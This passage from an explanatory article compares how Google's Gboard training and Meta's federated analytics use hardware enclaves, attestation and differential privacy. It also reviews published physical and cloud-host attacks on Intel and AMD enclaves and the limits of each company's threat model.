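| Watchers of the log | Notice a harmful policy and raise the alarm |
| Software on the phone | Make all the checks before it uploads anything |

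Users must also trust the phone's software. If it skipped the checks, it could send readable data to any server, and nothing in the enclaves would prevent it. Eichner and colleagues publish the code that makes the checks, but they acknowledge that the phone does not attest that it is running that code. Google's app is therefore harder for outsiders to check than its server. Few phones have suitable enclaves, and the apps that contain the code may be proprietary, so outsiders can't always rebuild them and compare fingerprints.

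Users do not have to trust one another, because the system adds enough noise to hide one person's contribution even if all the other uploads are fake. Secure aggregation alone would not protect that person in that case.

### Attacks on the enclaves

The system depends on hardware whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with physical access attaches a device to a server's memory and extracts secrets from its enclaves. According to the paper, the weakness that both attacks exploit can be fixed only by changing the processor.

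*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more powerful attack on current Intel and AMD servers. On Intel's chips, the researchers could forge the fingerprint in an attestation report, so that a program of the attacker's choice passed as a trusted one. The parts cost $159, not counting labour or research. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief access to the machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

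Two months later, attacks emerged that let a rogue cloud host read data in AMD's enclaves. One of them also lets the host change the data and forge attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Google's system uses this AMD technology as well as Intel's.

A forged report would be especially harmful here because the key service releases keys to any enclave whose report matches the policy. An attacker with a convincing forgery could obtain those keys. The public log would still look normal, because it lists the programs that may use the data and not the machines that have asked for keys.

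Google's designers anticipated physical attacks but excluded them from the threats they claim to resist. Eichner and colleagues reasoned that such attacks need a very high degree of sophistication and that no defence is known. The first reason is weaker now that the *DDRop* team, which includes a Google researcher, has published its designs. The manufacturers also treat these attacks as out of scope. Intel restated this position in its 2025 statement on *TEE.fail*, and SecurityWeek reports the same of AMD.

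A better reply is that few people can reach the machines. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than other sites. Guarding a data centre protects less against Google than against intruders, however, because the operator controls who enters. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other people who might gain access, including rogue technicians, suppliers who tamper with parts before delivery, and authorities that can compel access by law.

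Eichner and colleagues also argue that users' data is safe as long as either the hardware works as promised or the rest of the platform is uncompromised, so an attacker has to defeat both. Enclaves therefore add protection when Google is honest but an intruder has taken over some of its software. If Google itself were dishonest, which is the case the system was supposed to let outsiders check, only the hardware would protect the data.

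Even without breaking into the system, an operator can observe the size of encrypted messages, how long programs take and which parts of memory they use, and may be able to infer something about the data. Cheu and colleagues state that their system does not yet protect against this. Differential privacy does not prevent this either, since it limits only what the released results reveal.

Eichner and colleagues suggest eventually combining enclaves with multi-party computation, so that an attacker would have to break both protections. Their first version does not do this.

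### Meta's analytics system

Meta uses enclaves for a narrower purpose, in an analytics system that computes statistics and does not train models. This system is separate from PAPAYA, Meta's training system. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the analytics system on nearly 100 million Android phones.

Suppose an analyst wants to know the average time people spend in an app, by city and day. Each phone prepares a short report of its own totals. Before sending it, the phone checks the enclave's attestation and rejects the query if the query's privacy settings are too weak. The enclave adds the report to a running total and discards the original. Once enough phones have replied, the enclave adds noise, removes the results for any city and day with too few contributors, and releases the rest.

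The enclave never does anything more complicated than this, so other statistics have to fit the same pattern. To find a median, Meta's engineers first had phones report how many values lay below a guess, then adjusted the guess and repeated the process, typically 8 to 12 times. They later had each phone report only once, using several sets of ranges, each finer than the last, with 4,096 ranges in the finest set. The enclave adds up the counts in every range, and the analyst can read off the median or any other percentile from the totals.

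The two companies have made different choices about what to put in the enclave:

| | Google's Gboard training | Meta's analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Phone sends | Encrypted training examples | An encrypted summary |
| Enclave runs | Any program the policy names | Addition, removal of small groups, and noise |
| Phone has to reply | Once per upload | Once per query |
| Result | A trained model | A table of statistics |

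Meta's enclave code is easier to audit because it is short and does the same job for every query. A broken enclave would also expose less, since it receives summaries instead of raw examples. However, the system is less flexible. Srinivas and colleagues say their system could run federated learning but would be a poor fit, because training needs many rounds and large updates.

Both systems protect their keys against crashes by copying them between enclaves. Meta's system also saves encrypted snapshots of the running totals, which another enclave can load if the first fails. A snapshot becomes unreadable only if a majority of the enclaves holding its key are lost. Srinivas and colleagues note that adding more copies of a key takes few resources because keys are small.

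In Meta's test, a separate cloud company operated the enclave hardware, so Meta would have needed that company's help, or an intruder in the cloud company's data centre, to carry out a physical attack. Google's design allows Google to get the same kind of separation by renting enclaves from another provider.
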